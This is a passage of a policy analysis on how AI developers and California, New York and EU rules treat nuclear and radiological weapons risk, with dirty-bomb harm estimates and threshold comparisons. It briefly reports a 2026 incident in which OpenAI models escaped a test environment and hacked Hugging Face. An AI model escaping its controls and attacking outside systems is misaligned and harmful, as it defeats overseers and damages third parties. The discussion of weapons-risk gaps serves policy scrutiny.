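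A sceptic would say this changes little, because the Nth Country Experiment suggests that calculation was never the bottleneck. Three person-years is about 750 working days, and 750 such calculations would cost roughly $2,000. But the problems in the test were well defined, whereas Dobson and Selden had to work out for themselves what to calculate. Even if design became cheaper, the several hundred plutonium workers would still be needed.

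The result is harder to dismiss for a government that is short of physicists. Bajema and Zarka wrote that AI's role could grow dramatically if models mastered the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology, and they listed better robots as another possible turning point. Their study looked five to ten years ahead, but within about a year models have come much closer to mastering those laws, at least in theoretical calculation. The physics results do not show the same progress with robots or hands-on work.

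Advances in software affect weapons design mainly through simulation. AI agents can write and run engineering programs, and designers depend heavily on programs that predict what happens inside a weapon. But a newcomer also has to know whether those predictions are accurate. Dennis reports that between 10% and 30% of all American nuclear tests were used to check simulations, and that designers are often satisfied with a prediction within 25% of the result. A country that has never tested a weapon has no such data for checking its simulations, however good its programmers are.

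A nuclear programme might try to steal weapons data. Bajema and Zarka warn that as governments store more weapons information digitally, AI-assisted hackers will have more to steal. This concern has since grown, now that OpenAI has rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Skill at hacking may therefore make a model more useful to the programme than knowledge of nuclear physics would, and companies already test models for that skill.

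AI models are still weak at long projects. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). The models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. A novice who let a model run a weapons project would probably not notice such failures, while a government's engineers could correct many of them. This is another reason to expect governments to gain more from AI than novices would.

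### What anyone has measured

| Claim | Where it comes from | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Able newcomers can design a weapon from public sources | Nth Country Experiment, as told by the National Security Archive | Experiment without AI; experts judged the design, and nobody built it |
| Blueprints do not remove the need for practical skill | MacKenzie and Spinardi; Dennis | History and designers' recollections |
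| Well-resourced programmes gain more from AI than novices | Bajema and Zarka | Survey and interviews |
| AI could tip the balance towards concealment | Allison and Herzog | Mathematical model with assumed starting values |
| AI could ease secret enrichment | NTI | Interviews |
| Gemini 3 Pro's nuclear answers added little to the web | Google DeepMind | Test by expert red-teamers |
| A model can do most well-defined research calculations in physics | Chandra and colleagues | Test, with no weapons content |

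Only the last two rows are measurements of an AI model, and neither shows how far a model would advance a weapons programme. Google DeepMind's red-teamers judged individual answers, and the physics test used problems unrelated to weapons. The most useful comparisons would be between teams of newcomers with and without a model, and between government engineers with and without one. Published nuclear work includes neither, though biologists have begun such trials with novices.

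The expert opinions also come from a fairly small circle. The VCDNP published Bajema and Zarka's study and Case Lackner and Kara's report, and co-hosted the Frontier Model Forum's workshops. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where Herzog has a post and Bajema works, helped found the VCDNP. The experts' agreement that fissile material is the main barrier is well founded, since it also fits the history, but it should not count as several independent findings. It is more striking that they disagree over how far AI could help a government hide its work.

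## Does radiological risk belong with nuclear risk?

Most specialists regard the scarcity of fissile material as the best protection against nuclear terrorism. That scarcity does not protect against a radiological attack, because hospitals and factories routinely use other radioactive materials. Such an attack would mostly cause contamination, expense and fear, and official estimates of the harm are much lower than those for a nuclear explosion. AI companies still usually treat the two risks as a pair, or as two parts of CBRN. Grouping them helps organise experts and agencies, but it works badly for setting a limit on harm or choosing a test.

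### What the two risks share

Specialists in nuclear risk usually know something about radiological risk, and vice versa, since both fields involve radiation and how to detect it. OpenAI relied on this overlap when it tested its o1 model, having experts assess in a single exercise whether models could assist with "nuclear or radiological weapons development steps".

US agencies also handle the two risks together. The NNSA looks after the country's nuclear weapons and helps hospitals and businesses protect their radioactive material, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024). Border officials use the same detectors to scan cargo for smuggled nuclear and radiological material.

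The main treaty on nuclear terrorism also covers both. According to NTI's summary, attacks with a nuclear explosive or a radiation device are both acts of nuclear terrorism. The text published by the UK government defines "radioactive material" as nuclear material and other radioactive substances, so nuclear material is a type of radioactive material under the treaty.

In December 2023, the UN General Assembly adopted *Radiological weapons* (2023) by 164 votes to 4, with 13 abstentions. The resolution describes radiological weapons as "a unique category" that is "distinct and separate" from nuclear, chemical and biological ones. The Assembly wanted governments to fill a gap in arms control by negotiating a ban on states' use of radiological weapons, to add to existing agreements on the other three kinds. Because the resolution was about arms control, it is only weak support for separating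 the risks in an AI company's framework.

### Different materials and different attackers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian uses of radioactive material, describes a dirty bomb as a "weapon of mass disruption". According to its *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*, a nuclear explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb and could spread radiation over thousands of square miles, compared with a few blocks or miles for a dirty bomb. In most cases, the conventional explosive in a dirty bomb would hurt people more than the radiation would.

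The materials are also far more widespread than fissile material. The NRC and state regulators administer more than 22,000 licences, although the NRC says the vast majority of the licensed materials would be of no use in a dirty bomb. Between 2013 and 2023, the NRC recorded 4,356 incidents involving nuclear materials, including losses and thefts. It says most missing items are found quickly, with little or no exposure.

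The likely attackers also differ. GAO reports that the Department of Homeland Security considers lone offenders and domestic extremists the people in the United States most likely to seek a dirty bomb, and employees with authorised access the most likely to be involved in an attack. Anthropic dropped both risks from its thresholds on the grounds that access to materials is the bigger obstacle. That reason is weaker for radiological weapons, because these employees already have access. Lone offenders are also more likely than governments to use an ordinary commercial chatbot, where a company can refuse their requests or notice a pattern in them.

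### The Goiânia accident

The best-documented case of radioactive contamination in a city was an accident. In September 1987, two people in Goiânia, in central Brazil, took part of a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic because they thought it might have scrap value. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Radiation sources*, they damaged the capsule inside and sold the remains to a junkyard. The radioactive material glowed blue in the dark, and over several days friends and relatives came to see it and took fragments home. The contamination was discovered just over two weeks after the theft.

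The Goiania accident killed four people, and 20 needed hospital treatment. The authorities checked about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated. IAEA's *The radiological accident in Goiania* (1988) also reports that 28 people had radiation burns. Inspectors found significant contamination in 85 houses, and 200 people had to leave 41 of them. Workers demolished seven houses and removed the topsoil from large areas. The clean-up lasted until March 1988, involved over 700 workers and produced 3,500 cubic metres of waste, more than 275 lorry loads.

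Much of that burden came from the strict cleanup limits set for the city. The IAEA attributes the large volume of waste directly to these limits, which officials set under political and public pressure. The burden of a radiological event therefore depends partly on how authorities respond, which makes it hard to assign the risk a single severity.

The Goiânia contamination required none of the technical knowledge an AI model could add, since the people who spread the material did not know what it was. A deliberate attack would be different, but the accident suggests that controlling the material does more to prevent this kind of harm than controlling information.

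### Estimates of a deliberate attack

Rosoff and Von Winterfeldt (2007), in *A Risk and Economic Analysis of Dirty Bomb Attacks on the Ports*, studied attacks on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. They found that high doses would reach only a fairly small area, and that even a major release would cause tens or at most hundreds of cancers years later. But contamination would close the ports and could cause losses of tens of billions of dollars.

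The fear an attack causes can cost more than the damage. CREATE, a terrorism research centre at the University of Southern California, describes a study of an attack on the Los Angeles financial district. The study estimated that injuries, clean-up and closed businesses would cost just over $1 billion, but that the total over ten years would be nearly $16 billion because customers and workers would stay away. To estimate this effect, the researchers showed 625 people a mock newspaper article and newscasts. Asked about the situation six months after the attack, 41% said they would still not consider shopping or dining in the district, and employees wanted 25% higher wages on average to return. People may not act as they say they would, so the larger figure is much less certain than the smaller one.

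The highest estimates come from Sandia National Laboratories, as reported in GAO's *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019). Sandia's researchers estimated that a large dirty bomb could cause about $30 billion in damage and 1,500 deaths, and a considerably smaller one $24 billion and 800 deaths. They expected these deaths to result from the evacuation, with no immediate deaths from radiation. NRC staff reject GAO's case in their *Response to 2019 GAO Materials Security Audit*, saying it rests on "faulty assumptions" about the consequences and ignores how well federal, state and local agencies could respond.

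In May 2019, a subcontractor working for the NNSA accidentally broke open a sealed radioactive source in a University of Washington research building in Seattle. The leak was small, but the university closed the whole building until April 2021, and more than 200 researchers and laboratory staff had to move. The NNSA estimated the total cost at $156 million, according to GAO.

The auditors and the NRC disagree mainly about what counts as harm. The NRC bases its security rules on early deaths and serious health effects from radiation, and by that measure a dirty bomb is a minor threat. The NNSA and the Department of Homeland Security also count lost property, clean-up and economic disruption, which makes the threat look much larger. An AI company also has to choose which harms to count when it writes a harm limit.

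### Which harm limits would an attack pass?

The OpenAI Preparedness Framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's May 2026 legal compliance document uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of "property damages or losses", from a single incident.

The table applies both limits to the events and estimates above. It adds two scenarios that the Department of Homeland Security wrote for emergency planning, which Brookings (2016) reproduces from a 2005 report to Congress.

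| Event or estimate | Deaths | Cost | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion? | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goiânia, 1987 (IAEA) | 4 | No total given | Not on deaths | No on deaths and injuries |
| Seattle leak, 2019 (GAO) | None reported | $156 million | No | No |
| Los Angeles financial district (CREATE) | Not given | Just over $1 billion at first, nearly $16 billion over ten years | Yes, if all economic losses count | No |
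| Los Angeles and Long Beach ports (Rosoff and Von Winterfeldt) | Tens or at most hundreds of later cancers | Tens of billions | Yes, if all economic losses count | No |
| Smaller dirty bomb, Sandia (GAO) | 800, from evacuation | $24 billion | Yes | No |
| Large dirty bomb, Sandia (GAO) | 1,500, from evacuation | About $30 billion | Yes | Probably not, but close on deaths |
| Dirty bombs in three cities (Brookings) | 180 | Billions | Yes | No |
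| Nuclear explosion in a large city (Brookings) | Not given | Hundreds of billions | Yes | Yes |

Every estimate of a deliberate radiological attack falls between the two limits, though there is some doubt about those near either limit. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the higher limit is 40 times the lower one for deaths and 200 times for money. Even Sandia's large attack would cost only about a seventh of $200 billion. Its death toll comes much closer to the higher limit, and serious injuries during the evacuation could take it over.

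The lower limit is hard to apply to dirty bombs because most of their cost is not physical damage. If "losses" covers only property, the Los Angeles attack might fall just short, since its initial cost of just over $1 billion includes injuries and closed businesses. A wider reading would also count lost trade and higher wages. The Sandia estimates meet the limit on deaths alone. So does the three-city scenario, even if each city counts as a separate incident, because it averages 60 deaths per city.

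The planning scenarios also help explain why a company might drop radiological weapons and keep chemical ones. In the same list, a nerve-agent attack kills 6,000 people and an explosion that releases chlorine kills 17,500. The dirty bombs kill 180, not many more than the 100 who die in a scenario with ordinary bombs.

### The more feasible threat falls below the bar

OpenAI's higher limit measures the size of a harm and ignores how likely it is. A simple calculation shows how much this leaves out. Rosoff and Von Winterfeldt put the chance that an attack on the ports would succeed at about 10–40%, in what they called an exploratory analysis. If a successful attack cost $20 billion, the expected loss per attempt would be

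0.10 × $20 billion = $2 billion, up to 0.40 × $20 billion = $8 billion.

Suppose a nuclear explosion would cost $500 billion. An attempt to cause one would then need a 0.4% to 1.6% chance of success to match the expected loss from the radiological attempt. A small group's real chance may well be lower, so the radiological attempt could be the worse risk in financial terms. Counting deaths would shift the balance back towards the nuclear attempt, because an explosion in a city would kill far more people. The two loss figures are assumptions chosen from within the published ranges, but the comparison shows that the more severe threat does not necessarily pose the greater expected harm.

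These estimates support the earlier reading of why OpenAI tracks neither risk under its five criteria. Nuclear risk fails the measurability criterion, while radiological risk, though easier to test for, probably fails the severity criterion.

A plausible radiological attack would exceed the lower limit, so the objection about severity no longer applies. OpenAI's compliance document accordingly names radiological risk within CBRN. But OpenAI explains its handling of "nuclear and radiological threats" by repeating its reasons from April 2025, which concern nuclear weapons and do not explain the treatment of radiological risk. The top two of the three risk tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, so a model could become much more useful to a radiological attacker without reaching a higher tier.

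A better defence would be that AI adds little to the risk. Radioactive sources have been in civilian use for decades, Goiânia required no expertise, and an attacker could have done much the same with the tools of 2021, so radiological risk would fail OpenAI's requirement that the harm be new. This defence is plausible for general knowledge but weaker for a model that can carry out long tasks on its own, because such a model might also help with planning and deception. OpenAI has published no analysis that would settle the point.

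### Evaluations that separate the two

Few published evaluations of AI models report radiological risk separately. The main exception is Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro, in which red-teamers found the radiological answers less detailed than the nuclear ones. This is a reason to report the two separately, because a joint verdict of "minimal uplift" would have hidden the difference.

OpenAI's expert conversations with o3-mini produced one set of ratings for both risks, so readers cannot tell how many of the 54 Medium ratings concerned radiological weapons. The result on the harder set of nuclear questions is probably the closest to a published radiological score, although OpenAI did not present it as one. Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) applies a single threshold to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons,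 and its automated tests include a virology benchmark and a set of chemistry images.

Expert opinion on radiological risk is also limited. Bajema and Zarka's survey found that well-resourced programmes would gain the most from AI, but it covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, not radiological ones. The finding may not apply to radiological attackers, who need far fewer resources.

### The case for splitting the pair

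The strongest reason to separate the two is that a company can write a radiological test, have ordinary specialists grade it and publish a score without the classified knowledge that a full nuclear test needs. While the risks share an entry, the company can use the obstacle to nuclear testing as an excuse to skip the radiological tests too. OpenAI makes this more likely by putting nuclear research first. It says that its nuclear work also informs its work on radiological weapons, but knowing how nuclear weapon designers solve their problems would reveal little about a threat that depends on access to civilian materials.

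Separate entries could also have separate limits. A company could leave the nuclear test to government specialists and use a lower harm limit for radiological risk, much as Google DeepMind now has a lower CBRN threshold for "significant but not severe harm". The company could then choose safeguards that suit each risk. Monitoring user accounts for signs of intent might do more against a lone offender than withholding information that is already public.

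Separating the two could, however, lead companies to drop radiological risk. It probably stays in many policies only because it is part of CBRN, and on its own it might fail the severity test. A company with a small safety team could reasonably prefer to spend the effort on biology. A split makes more sense for thresholds and tests than for safeguards, because the same specialists can write refusal rules for both risks, and a classifier for nuclear conversations can also detect radiological ones with little extra work.

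A company that separated nuclear from radiological risk would also have to assign sabotage of nuclear plants explicitly to one category. Sabotage would cause harm by releasing radioactive material, as a radiological attack does, but the target and much of the expertise are nuclear, and the damage could be far greater than that from a dirty bomb. If the company defined the categories only by type of weapon, it could leave sabotage out of both.

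## What do California and EU law require on nuclear and radiological risk?

California law and the European Union's Code of Practice for AI both list nuclear and radiological weapons among the dangers that developers of the most powerful models must consider. Both let developers decide most of the details, including how capable a model must be to count as dangerous. A company can therefore name nuclear risk in its legal documents without setting a limit for it, as OpenAI did in May 2026.

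### How California defines a catastrophic risk

Governor Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

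The Act is about "catastrophic risk", which has three elements:

1. There is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to the harm.
2. The harm would come from a single incident, and would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
3. In that incident, the model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight.

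Nuclear and radiological weapons appear in the Act only in that list. In its opening findings, the legislature gave hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as its examples of catastrophic risk.

The definition covers expert-level assistance to anyone, whether a terrorist or a foreign government, so the Act covers the state programmes that Anthropic dropped from its thresholds in February 2026. But a government that builds a bomb and never uses it has not killed anyone or damaged any property, so California would have to argue that an explosion was a foreseeable result of the help.

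The weapons wording fits a dirty bomb better than sabotage of a nuclear plant. If someone used a model's advice to attack a plant, the radiation release might be catastrophic, but it is doubtful that the model would have helped create or release a "weapon". The case would be clearer if the model carried out a cyberattack on the plant by itself.

The property threshold creates another difficulty for radiological attacks. Property includes intangible property but not the value of shares. Contaminated buildings that nobody can use probably count as lost property, but losses from customers staying away and workers demanding higher wages probably don't, and those effects made up most of the nearly $16 billion in the Los Angeles study. The casualty threshold may be easier to reach because it counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

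### The exemption for public information

A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that anyone can find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Amendments added this and other exemptions to the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

The exemption matters more for nuclear weapons than for most other dangers because so much general information about nuclear weapons is public. Google DeepMind's red-teamers found that Gemini 3 Pro's nuclear answers were accurate and specific enough to act on, but little better than what is on the web. The Act probably wouldn't cover that kind of help.

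A workable plan that a model assembled from scattered public facts would be harder to classify, because the plan itself would not be public. In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren gave weight to the skill Howard Morland had needed to pick out the right facts and make the right guesses. If a California court took the same view, the plan would not be exempt. The exemption also does not count other AI models as public sources, so a developer cannot cite a rival's equally helpful chatbot to show that the information is already public.

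### What a company has to publish

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities, the safeguards it applies, the outside assessors it uses and the security of its models' weights. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

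Whenever the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. The summary covers only assessments done under the developer's own framework, so if that framework calls for no nuclear test, the developer has no nuclear result to summarise.

The Act does make it harder for a company to drop a test once the test is in its framework. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company that must have a framework, that maximum is 0.2% of yearly revenue.

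Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 lets a developer disclose a risk without having to reduce it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The objection seems stronger for nuclear risk, because transparency works by letting outsiders check what a company has done, and they can check very little about a company's tests for nuclear risk.

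Secrecy does not excuse a developer from publishing. It may black out passages to protect national security or comply with federal law, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A company could therefore report that it ran a nuclear assessment, along with who took part and what it concluded, and withhold the rest. It would have to store any Restricted Data under federal rules, which override the Act.

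The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This should discourage empty reassurance, but it may also lead a cautious company to say less about nuclear risk, since its staff cannot verify much of what they would say.

### What the EU Code asks of a signatory

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, falls into this category. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models whose providers have these duties.

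CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore cannot leave out CBRN on the grounds that it is too unlikely or too difficult to include. The Code also defines CBRN risk more broadly than California does. Its definition covers accidents as well as attacks, and help with dangerous materials as well as weapons, so it could include the theft of a radioactive source or sabotage of a plant. It sets no minimum number of deaths.

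For each of these risks, a signatory must:

1. write scenarios of how the harm could come about;
2. gather evidence that does not depend on the model, for example from published research, past incidents and interviews with experts;
3. test the model with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing;
4. model the risk and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be;
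5. compare the result, with a safety margin, against risk tiers defined by the model's abilities;
6. go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The Code allows signatories to use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four specified risks, so a company that finds CBRN risk hard to measure must still define measurable tiers for it.

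The chapter allows for secrecy by listing "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its examples of acceptable methods. It does not explain the phrase, which presumably means testing on open material that stands in for classified material. The nuclear question sets that OpenAI used in early 2025 might well qualify. The chapter's introduction also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet assess completely. Under that principle, gaps in what a company can learn about nuclear risk are a reason for more caution.

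Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their full framework within five business days of approving it, and a report on each model before release. They only have to publish summaries, and only if doing so helps to assess or reduce the risk. European regulators may therefore know more about a company's nuclear work than the public does, although a US company could not lawfully send them Restricted Data without authorisation.

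### New York's law starts in January 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a final, amended version in March 2026. The amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act's definition of catastrophic risk, as set out in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), uses the same harm thresholds and the same four kinds of weapon as California's.

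| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary way to meet duties under the AI Act |
| How nuclear and radiological risk enters | Expert-level help to create or release a weapon | Same | Enabling attacks or accidents, including help with materials |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property | Same | No figure |
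| Thresholds | Describe the thresholds the developer uses | Describe in detail how the developer assesses risks | Measurable tiers for CBRN |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | Up to 15 days, depending on the harm |

New York's law differs from California's in two ways that could matter for nuclear risk. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* stresses that companies' plans must describe "in detail" how they handle risks. New York has also given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office might be able to require a separate account of each kind of weapon, though it has not announced plans to do so. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

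### OpenAI's compliance document

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to serve as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. One of its four risk categories is CBRN, which OpenAI defines in almost the same words as the Code. OpenAI also repeats its April 2025 reasons for not fully studying nuclear risk and its promise to keep researching the subject.

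OpenAI's three CBRN tiers are:

- **Tier 1:** the model gives little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts.
- **Tier 2:** it helps people with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats.
- **Tier 3:** it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as a new disease agent, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

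A model that could do much of the work of a small country's weapon engineers would fit none of the three tiers. It would give more than the minor help of Tier 1. Tier 2 concerns novices and biological or chemical threats. The first part of Tier 3 does not expressly require the threat to be biological, but it does require a new one, and governments have had nuclear weapons since 1945.

This gap affects OpenAI's decisions as well as its paperwork. OpenAI judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable by reviewing the tiers in each category. It treats doubtful cases as over the threshold, but it cannot do this for nuclear risk, which has no threshold.

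OpenAI also gives more than 50 deaths as an example of severe harm, while California counts serious injuries too. The difference might matter for a radiological attack that injured many people and killed few, but OpenAI could still include such an attack because its figure is only an example.

### Is it enough to name the risk?

OpenAI has a fairly good argument under California law. The Act requires a developer to describe how it approaches the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer", and if OpenAI uses none for nuclear weapons, it has none to describe. The Act does not require a threshold for each kind of weapon, and OpenAI has openly explained why it treats nuclear risk differently.

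The counterargument is that the thresholds are supposed to identify models with abilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and the definition of that risk includes nuclear weapons. OpenAI's upper tiers could not identify a model whose only catastrophic risk involved nuclear weapons. California would need to persuade a court that the duty to describe an approach includes a duty to have an adequate one. There is little support for that reading in the text, because the legislature required disclosure and left the content to the companies.

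The EU Code is more demanding, and OpenAI's defence is weaker there. OpenAI can argue that the Code lists CBRN as a single risk, so one set of tiers is enough even if it describes only biology and chemistry. Read literally, this may be right, but the tiers must be "appropriate", and a signatory must use them to show that the whole CBRN risk is acceptable. The chapter also requires its commitments to be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Tiers do little for that purpose if no nuclear result can change which one a model falls into.

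However, the published document is only a summary, so it does not prove that OpenAI has broken the Code. The version OpenAI must give the AI Office could contain a nuclear tier or a fuller explanation.

No published legal commentary seems to address this question directly. The closest is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on putting California's law into practice. It treats the level of detail a framework needs as one of the choices California still has to make. If the state asked for an account of each type of weapon, OpenAI would have to say much more about nuclear and radiological risk than it does now.

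### Anthropic's and Google's documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), which lists nuclear risks among those the plan evaluates. Anthropic describes a tiered system for judging models' abilities in cyberattack, CBRN, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Its announcement does not give the wording of the tiers, so it does not show whether a nuclear result alone could move a model to a higher tier.

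Anthropic keeps this compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary. Two months before dropping nuclear and radiological weapons from that policy's thresholds, Anthropic praised California's law for ensuring that companies' safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That protection probably does not cover the voluntary policy. If Anthropic removed nuclear risk from its compliance framework, it would have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

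It is not entirely clear that a company can avoid the 30-day rule by calling one of its policies voluntary. The Act defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that definition. But a company has to designate some document as its framework, and a court would probably accept the one Anthropic chose.

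Google seems to have no separate compliance document and sets out its limits in the Frontier Safety Framework. Neither of the framework's two CBRN levels is limited to biology, so a dangerous nuclear result could in principle count towards them. These levels are closer to the wording of both laws than OpenAI's tiers are. However, Google's critical level concerns people with low to medium resources, whereas California's definition also covers help to a government.

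### What regulators have done

No regulator appears to have commented publicly on how any company handles nuclear or radiological risk. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports and companies' summaries of risk from internal use, does not have to publish its first annual report until 2027. That report will cover safety incidents in anonymous, combined form, so it is unlikely to reveal much about any one company.

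A 2026 incident showed how narrow the reporting duty is. OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had not covered the incident and that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it.

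The same gap would apply to a nuclear near miss. Most of the incidents a developer must report involve death, injury or other harm that has already happened. If a model gave a user a correct answer about a secret step in making a weapon, and no harm followed, the developer would probably have no duty to tell California. An employee who assesses such risks could still tell federal authorities or the state's Attorney General if the danger to the public was specific and substantial, and the Act forbids the company from retaliating.

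New York is still building its system. Its new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration for large developers on 10 November, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

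In the EU, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that the AI Office was understaffed. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, with faster hiring and higher pay.

### Federal proposals

Anthropic's proposals for federal law have narrowed much as its voluntary policy has. In 2025 it wanted Congress to make developers publish how they handle serious risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Its June 2026 proposal lists the catastrophic risks as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic accepts that a sufficiently strict federal law could replace state rules on the matters it covers, such as testing for catastrophic risk. If Congress passed such a law using Anthropic's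 list of risks, the state laws' references to nuclear weapons could lose much of their legal effect.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an outline with no named author that the *Washington Sun* posted in November 2026, proposes that the Department of Energy's laboratories work with the standards agency NIST and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would be based on the department's system for classifying nuclear hazards. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models.

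This would remove the main obstacle OpenAI describes, because the people setting the nuclear level would know the classified steps. Publishing the levels would be awkward, since a nuclear level precise enough to test against might reveal which steps are hardest. The laboratories could publish a general description and keep the test secret, much as the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that left out what it could not share. The outline does not define "weapons of mass destruction", so the agencies would have to decide whether the term includes a dirty bomb.
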